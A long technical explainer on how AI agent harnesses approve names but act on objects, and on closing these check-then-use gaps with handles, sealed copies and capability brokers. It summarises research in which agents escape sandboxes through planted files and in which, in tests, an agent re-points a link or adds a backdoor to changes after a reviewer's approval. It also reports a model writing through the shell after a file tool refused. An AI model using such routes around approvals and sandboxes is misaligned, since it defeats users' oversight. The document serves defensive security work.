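# Handles instead of names: using object capabilities to close check-then-use gaps in AI agents

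## Why a checked name can lead to a different object

An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces only text, and a harness, the software that acts on that text. The harness finds requests in the text, such as "read the file report.txt", and turns each one into a tool call, which may open a file, run a program, load a web page or change a record in an online account. Harnesses commonly run a policy check before such calls. The check may compare the request with a list of permitted commands, or show the request to the user and wait for approval.

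These checks mostly work on names. A name is a string, such as a path, a URL or an account label, that a program must resolve (look up) to find an object. An object is the particular file, process, connection or remote record that an action affects. In *Names Are Not Objects*, an analysis of exploits against coding agents, Commey (2026) explains that people write policies in terms of names for a practical reason, which is that the model emits names and a human can read them. The operating system, however, acts on objects. If one step resolves a name for the check and a later step resolves it again for the action, the two lookups can find different objects, and the tool then acts on an object the user didn't approve.

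A check-then-use gap is the interval between checking something and using it. Security researchers call it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. An old remedy from operating systems is to pass handles instead of names. Trusted software resolves the name once, gets approval for the object it found, and passes on a handle, which is a reference to that object. The holder can then use the object without looking the name up again.

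### One request, two runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise report.txt, a file in a project folder. The same computer has a private file outside that folder that the user would never let the agent read. In the first run, the harness checks the path and later opens it.

1. The model writes a request to read report.txt.
2. The harness looks the path up, finds an ordinary report inside the project folder, and asks the user whether the agent may read report.txt. The user agrees, and the harness records the approval against the string "report.txt".
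3. Another process changes the folder so that report.txt leads to the private file. A symbolic link, which is a directory entry that redirects to another path, is enough.
4. The tool gives the string to the operating system's kernel and asks it to open the file. The kernel resolves the path afresh and opens the private file.
5. The tool returns the private text to the model.

No component malfunctioned. The user approved a string and the tool opened the file it named, but nothing ensured that this was still the file the harness had examined in step 2.

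An attacker may cause step 3, but an ordinary program that reorganises files could have the same effect. Commey points out that the agent itself is well placed to cause it, because it can ask to run a program that leaves the change behind. There is also plenty of time for the change to happen. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace, and a prompt that waits for a person can stay open far longer.

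The second run adds a broker, a trusted process outside the model's reach. The broker resolves names, applies policy, and either performs actions itself or issues handles. The handle here is a file descriptor, the number a Unix process uses for a kernel table entry that refers to an open file, directory or socket.

1. The model writes the same request, and the harness forwards it to the broker.
2. The broker opens report.txt. The kernel resolves the path and returns a descriptor. Nothing has reached the model yet.
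3. The broker inspects the open file through the descriptor, applies the policy to what it finds, and asks the user to approve that file.
4. Another process re-points report.txt at the private file.
5. The broker passes the descriptor to the tool, which reads from it and gets the report.

The path is re-pointed as before, but this doesn't affect the read because nothing looks up the path after step 2. According to the Linux man page for *open(2)*, the system call that opens files, removing the path or making it refer to another file doesn't affect an existing descriptor.

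The re-pointing could also happen before the broker opens anything. The broker then opens and inspects the private file, so it can refuse the request or show the user where the path leads. Commey cites a disclosure in which six coding assistants wrote through a link in the project to a file in the user's home directory, while their approval dialogs showed the name of the link. A broker that displayed only the requested string would make the same mistake, even with a sound descriptor.

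### The file race behind the example

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analyses the pattern of the first run in Unix programs that have an administrator's powers but act for ordinary users. Such a program should write to a file only if the user could do so without its help. To check this, it calls `access` to test the user's permission on a path, then calls `open` to open the path. Each call resolves the path separately, so if the path points to a different file by the second call, the program opens a file whose permissions it has not checked. Debian's manual page for `access` warns that checking a file this way before opening it creates a security hole.

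On their account, an exploitable flaw needs two conditions. The programming condition is that the code has an interval between two calls, and the second call relies on what the first established. The environmental condition is that an attacker can invalidate what the first call established during that interval. A program that meets only the programming condition is safe from this kind of attack, for example because the file is in a directory the attacker cannot alter.

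Whether the programming condition holds depends on how each call refers to the file. A path is an indirect pointer. The kernel follows it one directory at a time, and someone could redirect it at any of them. A descriptor points directly to the file. Bishop and Dilger's analysis gives the following results for pairs of calls:

| The check refers to the file by | The use refers to it by | Can re-pointing the name separate the two? |
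|---|---|---|
| Path | Path | Yes |
| Path, in a call that returns no descriptor | Descriptor, opened separately | Yes |
| Descriptor | Path | Yes |
| Path, in the call that creates the descriptor | That descriptor | No |
| Descriptor | The same descriptor | No |

For the environmental condition they define a function w(I, x), which is true if some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a path that runs through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f, they prove that

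w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One changeable component anywhere along the path makes the whole path untrustworthy. This is awkward for coding agents, whose job is to change files in the project folder. Once the agent itself counts as untrusted, the environmental condition holds for practically every path inside that folder, and the programming condition is the one left to remove. The second run removes it.

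Searching existing code for these intervals only partly helps. Bishop and Dilger's prototype scanner reported 24 possible intervals in one version of the mail program sendmail, and a person had to sort through them. They also show that no analysis can solve the detection problem in general.

Lilienthal and Hong looked for the same pattern in agents by hand-labelling 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an early tool call reads some state and a later call assumes that the state has not changed. These tasks are opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and many presumably involve altered contents, such as an edited calendar, rather than a name that now points to a different object.

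### Joining the reference to the right to use it

The second run protects only one read of one file. If the tool that reads the file runs under the user's account, it can still open the private file by name whenever something prompts it to. This kind of permission is called ambient authority. A program has it because of who runs the program, and can use it on any object it can name. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, uses the example of a web browser, which processes pages and images from untrusted sources while having access to everything its user owns. A harness that runs tools under the user's account is in much the same position.

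The alternative goes back to the 1960s. *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many computations at once. They gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated what the computation could do with it, such as read or execute it. A program used an entry by giving its position in the list. If the entry did not exist or did not permit the operation, the system stopped the program. People still needed readable names, so the design kept directories, where a program could exchange a name for a capability and use the capability from then on.

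A capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and carries the right to perform certain operations on it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the reason for combining the two with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it a licence to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

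There was no race in this case. The name referred to the billing file throughout, so resolving it only once would not have helped. The compiler was acting for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. Hardy explains that the compiler could not simply reject names in the system directory, because a user might have a legitimate reason to write there, and that a list of forbidden files would need an update whenever somebody added a file. Tymshare's programmers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file had fourteen Boolean operators.

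With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes through it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one. The compiler writes statistics through a separate capability that it holds for its statistics file. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recreates the case with ordinary Unix features. A launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The descriptor's number is not secret, but a process cannot obtain a new object by guessing numbers, because the kernel looks up each number in that process's own table. Descriptors match capabilities imperfectly, since, as Watson and colleagues note, even a read-only descriptor lets its holder change the file's permissions.

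An agent's harness is the same sort of deputy. It works for the user but takes paths from a model that may have gotten them from a hostile web page. If the broker sent the reading tool only an identifier for the approved report, the tool would have to open the file on its own authority, which also covers the private file. If the broker instead granted the tool a general right to read the user's files, a name would determine which file the tool read at the moment of use. Passing the tool a descriptor for the opened report avoids both problems.

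The broker is still a deputy because it uses its own wide authority to resolve names that the model chose, so security depends heavily on its check of the resolved object. Capability discipline, the rule that a program can affect only objects for which it holds capabilities, keeps the tools behind the broker from becoming deputies too. Developers can apply this rule with Capsicum, an extension to the FreeBSD operating system, or WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly programs.

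### When the approved object is the used object

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, supply notation that works for files as well. Let Bind(a, s) be the concrete target of an action a when the world is in state s. Write s_c for the state at the check and s_u for the state at the use. Their condition for a vulnerability is

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

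so that the same action, issued unchanged, lands on a different target. The question for a designer is under what conditions a system can guarantee Bind(a, s_c) = Bind(a, s_u), whatever else changes in between.

A handle ensures that the object checked is the object used, because the action's target no longer depends on resolving a name. A system that has to look the name up twice can also ensure this if it prevents untrusted parties from changing what the name refers to between lookups, or if it records the approved object's identity and refuses the action when the second lookup reaches a different object. Commey's broker uses the second method for reads. It records the file's inode number, which the file system uses to identify the file, and rejects the request if the file it reaches at use has a different number.

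Both methods work only if the approver judged the object the name resolved to, and the tool has no authority of its own to reach a different one. Each approval must also apply to a single request. Commey's broker accepts an approval once, and only for the reviewed parameters, because an agent could otherwise reuse it with different arguments.

Even when all of this holds, the same object can have different content or produce a different effect. If someone edits report.txt in place after the user approves it, the descriptor from the second run will return the edited text. Bishop and Dilger distinguished a change in what a name refers to from a change in the object itself. Jiang and colleagues describe a web version, in which an agent decides to buy at the displayed price, the page updates the price, and the agent then presses the button it intended to press.

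The effects of running an approved file can change even if the file does not. If an approved script calls a second program, its effects depend on what that program does when the script runs. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reports the name "approval laundering" for one form of this, in which the approval record lists the command that starts the work but omits the effects that other tools then trigger.

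## Finding where an agent resolves a name after approval

To replace names with handles, a developer first has to find where software looks names up. Most lookups happen after the policy check, in the shell, the operating system and the programs that the agent starts, so a developer who examines only the check will miss them. One way to find them is to follow a tool call from the model's text to its final effect and write down every component that parses or resolves something on the way.

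### Auditing one tool call

1. Describe the final effect in terms of objects, such as the file that changes, the program that runs or the server that receives data.
2. Find the check. Record exactly what it reads, such as a command string or a path, and what it stores when the answer is yes.
3. List every component that handles the call, in order. For each one, note what it has to work out and what it consults to do so, such as a folder, an environment variable or a configuration file.
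4. Mark each component that works something out for itself instead of using an object that the check already found.
5. For each marked component, ask who can change what it consults, and whether it interprets its input in the same way as the check.
6. Repeat the exercise for every other tool that can produce the same effect.

The list in step 3 should start before the check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let code from an untrusted project run before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Someone who started the audit at the dialog would have missed this flaw, which Anthropic has since patched.

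In step 5, the question of who can change things is Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition. The question about interpretation is included because two programs can read the same thing differently even when nothing changes, such as a command checker and the shell that later runs the command. Joshi (2026) calls these failures "two readers" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a desktop harness developer's catalogue of 30 design decisions. According to Joshi, the easiest general test is to feed both readers the same generated inputs and compare the results.

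### The audit applied to "git status"

Git is a version-control program that keeps a project's history in a store called a repository. Its status command reports which files have changed, so many policies would let an agent run it without asking. Suppose a checker finds "git status" on its list of permitted commands, and the harness passes the string to a shell. Several things are still undecided at that point:

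| Component | What it works out after the check | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Which words make up the command | Quoting rules, aliases and variables |
| Shell | Which program file "git" refers to | The search path and the folders on it |
| Operating system | Which folder the command runs in | Earlier changes of folder, and links along the path |
| Git's option parser | What behaviour the arguments request | The complete list of arguments |
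| Git's repository search | Which repository to report on | Files in the folder and its parents, and environment variables |
| Git's configuration reader | Which settings apply | Configuration files, including the repository's own |
| Git | Which helper programs to start | Names of programs in those settings |

The last three rows are the most serious. As Commey explains, a repository contains configuration that can make git run other programs, and git uses the configuration of any folder it treats as a repository. A command on the read-only list can therefore run code that a stranger chose. If the files arrived with the project, the attacker doesn't need to win a race, because the files were in place before the check.

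Joshi suggests four conditions for treating a git status command as read-only. No option may point git at another folder or configuration. The command may not also change folders, and it may not create a repository's files before checking the status. Neither the current folder nor its parents may contain the files of a bare repository (one stored without the usual project files) or an unverified link to a repository elsewhere. A harness that applies these conditions will ask for approval more often.

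A wider rule underlies them: a command may run without asking the user only if the checker reads every character as the shell would. Joshi reports that the harness described in the catalogue does not yet follow this rule. Commey's broker avoids some of the problem by deciding in advance what names refer to. For example, it chooses git's program file when it starts, and it tells git which repository to use.

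### Five layers where names and objects diverge

Commey sorts published exploits against coding agents into five layers, which can serve as a list of places to audit.

| Layer | Name the check reads | Object that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | The path string | The file that the kernel opens |
| Argument vectors | The command and its arguments | The behaviour that the program selects |
| Repository configuration | The repository's files | The code that git runs |
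| Files for other tools | A path in the project folder | The program that another tool runs later |
| Approvals | The text that a person approved | The request that executes |

**Paths.** A path check can fail even when no symbolic link is involved. A hard link is an additional directory entry for the same file. It contains no redirection, so resolving the path does not reveal the file's other name. The default file system on macOS ignores letter case, so .ENV and .env lead to the same file, and a rule that matches only one spelling fails to protect it.

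An **argument vector** is the list of words a program receives when it starts. A checker may recognise the command at the front of the list but miss a later option that writes a file or selects a different repository. Git also accepts abbreviations of its long options, so a filter that looks only for the full spelling misses the shortened forms. Commey cites an incident in which an option to a permitted history-viewing command overwrote the repository's configuration. The next routine file comparison then ran a program named in the new configuration. For interpreters such as Python, checking the arguments is never enough, because an interpreter accepts an entire program as an argument.

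**Repository configuration.** The "git status" example above belongs here. The approved command stays the same while the repository determines what code runs.

**Files for other tools.** In this layer, the gap can outlast the agent's session. The agent writes a file it is allowed to write in the project folder, and the sandbox around its commands (limits that the operating system enforces) works as intended. Later, an editor outside the sandbox opens the folder and runs the file as a start-up task. Commey describes seven sandbox escapes, most of which relied on a planted file like this and did not break the sandbox. Rules about folder names only partly help, because the tools recognise some folders by their contents. Git, for instance, accepts a folder with any name as a repository if it contains the right entries. An auditor therefore has to treat what other programs will do with a file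 as part of the effect of writing it.

Besides reusing an approval with different arguments, an agent can change what the names in an approved request refer to. A Git commit, for example, saves a set of prepared changes to the project's history. If the approval does not cover the changes themselves, the agent can replace them after the user's review.

Some of these failures are not races. In a race, one rule for resolving an action gives different targets in two states of the world, so that Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). With a misread argument vector, the state s can stay the same throughout and the targets still differ:

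Bind_check(a, s) ≠ Bind_use(a, s)

because the checker and the program interpret a by different rules. Running the check closer to the action does nothing about this. One component has to do the parsing, and the action has to use its parsed result instead of the original string.

### The gap between two tool calls

Commey's layers mostly concern checks by the harness. The model also makes informal checks when it reads something with one tool call and acts on it with a later one. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench to study these informal checks. They started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed those with fewer than two tool calls and those designed to test prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). They labelled the remaining 66 by hand, based on AgentDojo's reference sequences of tool calls, and marked 56 as vulnerable.

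The labels were assigned without running any attacks, so a "vulnerable" label does not show whether anyone could exploit the task or what harm would follow. A task that reads a calendar and then adds an event gets the same label as one where a stale reading would send money to the wrong account.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** They had the user's request reworded to discourage plans that check first and act later. Vulnerable plans fell from 55 of the 66 tasks to 53.
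- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and judged, for every ordered pair, whether the two could form a vulnerable check and use. A monitor then watched for those pairs and halted the agent when one came up. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% among the sequences that their own agent planned.
- **Fusing tools.** They combined flagged pairs into single tools, so that the harness made both calls without going back to the model in between. In the Slack environment, the average interval fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. In a test of all three defences together on the full set of tasks, it fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

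The monitor's poor results support the case for auditing complete calls. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these results to the monitor having only tool descriptions, whereas the human labellers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. A developer who looks for risky pairs in a list of tools has about as little information as the monitor had.

With all three defences in place, the share of vulnerable executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that the agent actually made) fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to five, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 of the 66 plans being vulnerable. These percentages may come from the monitor, since a detector that finds 14% of vulnerable plans would flag about eight of the 55.

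Fusing had the clearest effect, but it only shortens the interval. The fused tool still reads before it acts, and another process can make a change during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Fusing is also suitable only when the model has no decision to make between the two calls. If the agent must read an invoice and decide whether to pay it, fusing the two steps would remove that decision.

### A page that changes before the click

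The same kind of gap exists within a single action when an agent operates a web browser. The agent captures the page, a model takes several seconds to produce an action, and the agent then clicks on a page that has kept running. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In some cases the interface changed, as when a pop-up covered the intended button. In others the data changed, such as a price that rose past the user's limit, or something expired, such as a one-time password.

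Seven of the ten agents failed every case. They act by screen coordinates, so their clicks land on whatever is at that position when they arrive. The other three refer to page elements, such as a particular button, and passed every case in which the interface changed. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. But these three agents failed every case in which data changed or something expired.

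A reference to an element thus gives some of the protection of a handle, but like a handle, it does not stop the data from changing. Some agents instead identify elements with a selector, a textual description that the browser resolves again at the time of the click, so even the button itself is not fully protected.

Jiang and colleagues' defence looks for signs that the page has changed, without altering the target of the click. While the model is planning, monitors in the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout. The agent checks these records just before the click, and if it finds any changes, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the defence to one of the ten agents and ran each of 14 cases ten times. Page changes misled the agent in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. Telling the agent in its instructions to watch for page updates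 made no measurable difference. The monitoring added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but it can interrupt the agent over harmless changes, such as an advertisement that refreshes.

About 0.13 seconds still pass between the final inspection and the click. To estimate the risk, Jiang and colleagues use a simple model in which the inspection happens at a random moment between a and b seconds after the agent captures the page, and the remaining window lasts w seconds. An attacker who picks the best moment for a change succeeds with probability

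p_max = w / (b − a), if w < b − a

The agent took roughly 10 to 15 seconds to plan, so the formula gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. Test attacks succeeded less often than that. A change at a fixed 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds in 3 of 1,000.

They conclude that exploiting the window is impractical. That seems fair for a single visit to a page, but a website with many visiting agents gets many attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who can make about 350 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Under the formula, the risk also grows as the agent's timing becomes more predictable. If the planning time varied by only half a second, the same window would give the attacker up to a 26% chance. If it varied by less than 0.13 seconds, a well-timed change would always succeed. Faster models could therefore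 weaken the defence even if the defence itself doesn't change.

To close the window, the browser would have to validate the page and perform the action in one step, which browsers currently cannot do for an outside agent. Jiang and colleagues propose an interface that would let the agent submit an action with a condition on the page. The browser would reject the action if the condition no longer held.

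### What deployed coding agents do about paths and open files

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of how a model behaves. In others a real model made the decisions, with five runs for each combination of agent and setting.

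They found that path checks apply to individual tools, not to everything the agent does. In its most permissive mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even through a symbolic link, but a shell command could still write to the same location. When a real model ran the agent, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. The file tools in Claude Code and Codex CLI did not refuse such writes in their most permissive modes. In their stricter modes, Claude Code relies on an approval prompt and Codex CLI on a kernel-enforced sandbox. Network checks were similarly limited. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but shell commands reached an internal host under all three agents. Step 6 of the audit is needed because a handle in the file tool would protect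 very little if the shell could still open files by name.

Li and colleagues also compared the agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms. They concluded that agents lack the table of open files that makes file descriptors possible. The file tools take a path as an argument, and the researchers found nothing in the harness that tracks references to opened files. They based this conclusion on an analysis of documentation and design and did not test it experimentally. If they are right, these harnesses have nowhere to keep a reference to an approved file between tool calls, so each call has to resolve the path again.

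The one partial safeguard against stale information was in Claude Code's own writing tool, which rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it. The equivalent tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer version when a script called them, as did shell commands under all three agents. But with a real model, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model read the file again or only added to it. That result depends on the model's habits, and an attacker who controls the model through injected text would not follow them.

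A sandbox around shell commands may not solve the problem with names either. Joshi points out that the sandbox's rules match paths and operations, regardless of which file is behind a path. If a rule forbids reading a file of login keys, a command that can move the file to a permitted location can read the keys there. A hard link made earlier has the same effect. Joshi advises forbidding commands from creating, renaming or removing the protected path and each of its parent folders, including paths that do not exist yet. Joshi rates this advice as believed rather than fully tested, and the catalogue's evidence comes mainly from one harness, assessed by its own developer.

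Deployed agents give out identifiers for some objects, such as background tasks, but these do not always refer to the right thing. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a task by its identifier, the tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. In Gemini CLI, the identifier refers to a shell wrapped around the command, and the agent has no tool for stopping the task. Codex CLI stopped the correct process by sending an interrupt to the terminal session where it was running.

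## Deciding what a handle must hold fixed

An audit shows where components look names up after approval. At each of those places, the developer has to decide what the approval relied on, because resolving a name once fixes only which object the action reaches. Suppose a reviewer lets an agent run deploy.sh, a script that uploads a new version of a website, on a test server. That approval may depend on six things:

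- The object's identity: which file the broker found under the name deploy.sh.
- The permitted operations: the reviewer agreed to running the script, which does not include editing or deleting it.
- The content: the text of the script that the reviewer read.
- The request's arguments: here, the word that selects the test server instead of the public one.
- Surrounding state: facts outside the file and the request that made the action acceptable. The reviewer may have agreed because the head of a branch, the latest commit in one line of a project's history, had passed its tests. For a payment, the relevant state might be an account balance.
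- The time allowed: how long the approval lasts, and how many times the agent may use it.

Few approvals depend on all six. If a user lets an agent add lines to a log, for example, a handle that held the log's content fixed would stop the agent from adding them.

### Approvals that cover too little

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) sorts 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products by what went wrong with the approval. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the agent's effect, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, a fact behind the approval changed, but the approval remained valid. The sample is small and includes only flaws that somebody found and fixed, but it suggests developers should worry about what an approval leaves out at least as much as about races.

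Handles often fail to fix the arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two kinds of approval for an agent that has read private data and can send messages. If the user approves the sending tool, the next message can contain anything, so an injected instruction can use the approval to send the private data. If the user approves the exact message, an injected call succeeds only if the private data happens to be identical to the approved text.

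Fixing a request's exact arguments still does not fix the objects they name. Commey found this flaw in an early version of the broker described above, which tied approvals only to a request's parameters. In one test, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link. The agent then re-pointed the link at a file of passwords, and the approval still matched. In another, the reviewer approved committing a corrected typo, and the agent added a backdoor to the prepared changes before committing them.

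Commey fixed both flaws by tying approvals to the resolved object and, for git, to the current commit, the branch and the prepared changes. Both attacks worked again in a test version that kept the exact parameters but dropped these ties. The recorded git state leaves out some other branches and the files in the working folder, so Commey does not claim the same protection for commands such as merge and rebase.

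Surrounding state is the hardest of the six to specify, because almost anything could be relevant. Refusing to act whenever anything about a record has changed is too strict, as *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is eligible for promotion. A routine audit update raises the snapshot's version number without affecting its eligibility. A failed validation also raises the number, but may make promotion unsafe. Comparing version numbers blocks the promotion in both cases. Checking eligibility at the moment of the write blocks it only after the failed validation, but the developer has to know in advance which facts matter.

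The rules behind an approval can change too. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) discusses files that pass a malware check and later turn out to be malicious, although their bytes have not changed. If the recipient verifies only a signature from the earlier check, the check-then-use gap remains, so the paper's design has the recipient ask the server again just before use. For similar reasons, *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) ties an approval to the authority and policy that justified it as well as to the exact action. An expiry time at least limits how long an outdated approval can remain valid.

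### What each kind of handle fixes

The table compares six mechanisms. A directory handle is a descriptor for a folder that lets a program open the files inside. A content hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. A sealed copy is a copy that the kernel lets nobody modify. A scoped token is a credential that a service accepts only for stated operations, resources and times. A pre-bound request is a complete request that the broker stores at approval and later executes from the stored copy.

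| Mechanism | Identity | Operations | Content | Arguments | Surrounding state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open descriptor | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Directory handle | The folder only | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Content hash | No | No | Yes, if the action uses the hashed bytes | No | No | No |
| Sealed copy | Yes, of the copy | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scoped token | If it names a permanent identifier | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
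| Pre-bound request | If it names a permanent identifier | Yes | Only what the request carries | Yes | With a version condition | With an expiry time |

An open descriptor only partly fixes which operations its holder can perform, since even a read-only descriptor can let the holder change the file's permissions. *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum* (Anderson, Godfrey and Watson, 2017) explains that Capsicum prevents this by attaching to each descriptor a list of rights that the holder can shorten but never extend.

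A directory handle keeps referring to the same folder after someone renames it. But programs still look up the files inside by name, and anyone who can write in the folder can make those names lead to other files.

A program cannot open a file with a content hash, so it is not a reference. The hash also doesn't distinguish between two identical files. This is a problem when the agent is supposed to change one particular file, but not when only the content matters, as with a script.

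For the deployment script, a broker could combine a sealed copy of the file with a stored request containing the arguments and an expiry time. The surrounding state would need its own check when the script runs.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks every tool call just before it runs, offers a rule for cases where a developer is unsure. PACE stores each argument either as a value or as a handle to one version of a resource, and its later checks read only what it stored. If a resource allows neither, PACE refuses the call. Under this rule, an agent could not act on a live data feed unless the harness first saved a snapshot of it.

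### The approved script is renamed or edited

Suppose the broker opens deploy.sh and keeps the descriptor. The reviewer reads the script through the broker and approves it. Before the script runs, another process changes it in one of two ways.

In the first case, the process writes a new script under a temporary name, then renames it to deploy.sh. As with report.txt, the name now refers to the new file, while the broker's descriptor still refers to the old one, so the broker runs the approved text if it uses the descriptor. The kernel keeps the old file as long as a descriptor refers to it, even if the file no longer has a name.

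In the second case, the process opens the existing file for writing and changes some of its bytes. The name and the broker's descriptor still lead to the same file, so the inode numbers would match if the broker compared them, but the script that runs is different from the one the reviewer read. Opening the file in read-only mode would not have helped, because that restricts only what the broker can do through its own descriptor.

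| Change after approval | Script run by name | Script run through the descriptor | Script run from a sealed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rename puts a new file in its place | New text | Approved text | Approved text |
| A process edits the file in place | Edited text | Edited text | Approved text |

Neither change has to be an attack. Many editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it, so if a developer corrects a mistake in deploy.sh after the approval, the broker may run the uncorrected version. The approval permitted this, but the broker should tell the user that the file under that name has changed.

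### Stopping the content from changing

The simplest remedy is a private copy. The broker reads deploy.sh once into storage that no tool can write to, shows that copy to the reviewer, and later runs the same copy. According to *memfd_create(2)* in the Linux man-pages, copying data before checking and using it is the typical defence when a process shares memory with another it doesn't trust.

The broker must make the copy before the review. If someone edits the original during the copying, the copy may mix old and new text, but the reviewer will see the mixture and can reject it. Copying takes time and space, and a script that finds other files relative to its own location may fail when it runs from the copy's location. The copy must also be stored where the tools cannot reach it, and ordinary file permissions will not ensure this if the broker and the tools run under the same user account.

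Linux offers a stronger kind of copy through memfd, an anonymous file in memory with no path in the file system. A program can add seals to a memfd, after which the kernel refuses certain changes. The broker would use it as follows:

1. It creates a memfd with sealing allowed and writes the script into it.
2. It removes any writable shared mapping of the file, meaning any region of memory through which a process could still alter it. The kernel rejects the write seal while such a mapping exists.
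3. It adds seals against writing, shrinking and growing. With the write seal alone, a process could still cut off the end of the script, which might contain a final safety check.
4. It reads the sealed copy, applies the policy, and shows the text to the reviewer.
5. After approval, it runs the script from the same copy.

*F_GET_SEALS(2const)* in the Linux man-pages explains that seals belong to the file, not to a descriptor, so they restrict every process that holds the file, including the broker. Nobody can remove a seal. A weaker seal blocks future writes but lets existing writable mappings keep changing the file, so it would not protect an approved script.

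The main limitation is that seals work only on memfds, so the broker has to seal a copy of deploy.sh rather than the original file. The copy takes up memory and disappears once no process refers to it, so an approval left waiting overnight would be lost if the computer restarted.

A third option, fs-verity, protects a file on disk. It is a feature of the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems (*fs-verity*, Linux kernel documentation). When a program enables it for a file, the file becomes read-only, and the kernel checks all data read from it against stored hashes.

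The stored hashes form a Merkle tree. The file system divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, and repeats this until one hash remains. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a block and each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below. For a large file, the tree adds roughly

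1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

of the file's size, or less than 1%. The kernel can check one part of a file without reading the rest, and a program can retrieve the digest for the whole file in constant time.

As with seals, the broker should enable fs-verity before the review. The kernel will not enable it while any process has the file open for writing, so once the call succeeds, no writer remains. If the broker enabled fs-verity after the review, it might lock in an edit that the reviewer never saw.

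The broker also has to keep the descriptor or compare the digest with the approved one, because other processes can still rename or delete the protected file and put another in its place. Building the tree can be slow for a large file. Developers can no longer edit the protected file in place, so fs-verity suits an approved tool better than a script that a team is still changing. The documentation recommends it mainly for files such as programs that a package manager installs.

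The fourth remedy is content-addressed storage, which names each item by the hash of its content. Git stores the contents of committed files this way. An edited script gets a different name, so an approval for the old name cannot cover the new text. The Unix program sudo, which lets permitted users run commands with an administrator's powers, has a similar rule. Miller (2020), in *Grant permission by "digest" only?*, announced that sudo 1.9.0 would let an administrator permit any command whose content matches a listed hash, whatever its path.

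With this approach, every edit needs a new approval, even one that only corrects a comment. The store also has to keep old versions while approvals refer to them. A hash in a name protects an item only if the program that fetches it checks that the bytes match the hash.

### Hashing the bytes that run

A hash describes the bytes that went into it. It says nothing about what a later read of the same file will return. Let read(f, t) be the bytes that a program gets from file f at time t, and let H be the hash function. A broker that hashes a file and then reads it again performs these steps:

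check that H(read(f, t₁)) = h, then run read(f, t₂)

If someone changes the file between t₁ and t₂, the broker verifies one script and runs another. The safe version has only one read:

b = read(f, t₁), check that H(b) = h, then run b

The bytes b must stay where no other process can change them. A second read is also safe if the file cannot change between reads, so a broker can hash a sealed memfd and then run the script from it.

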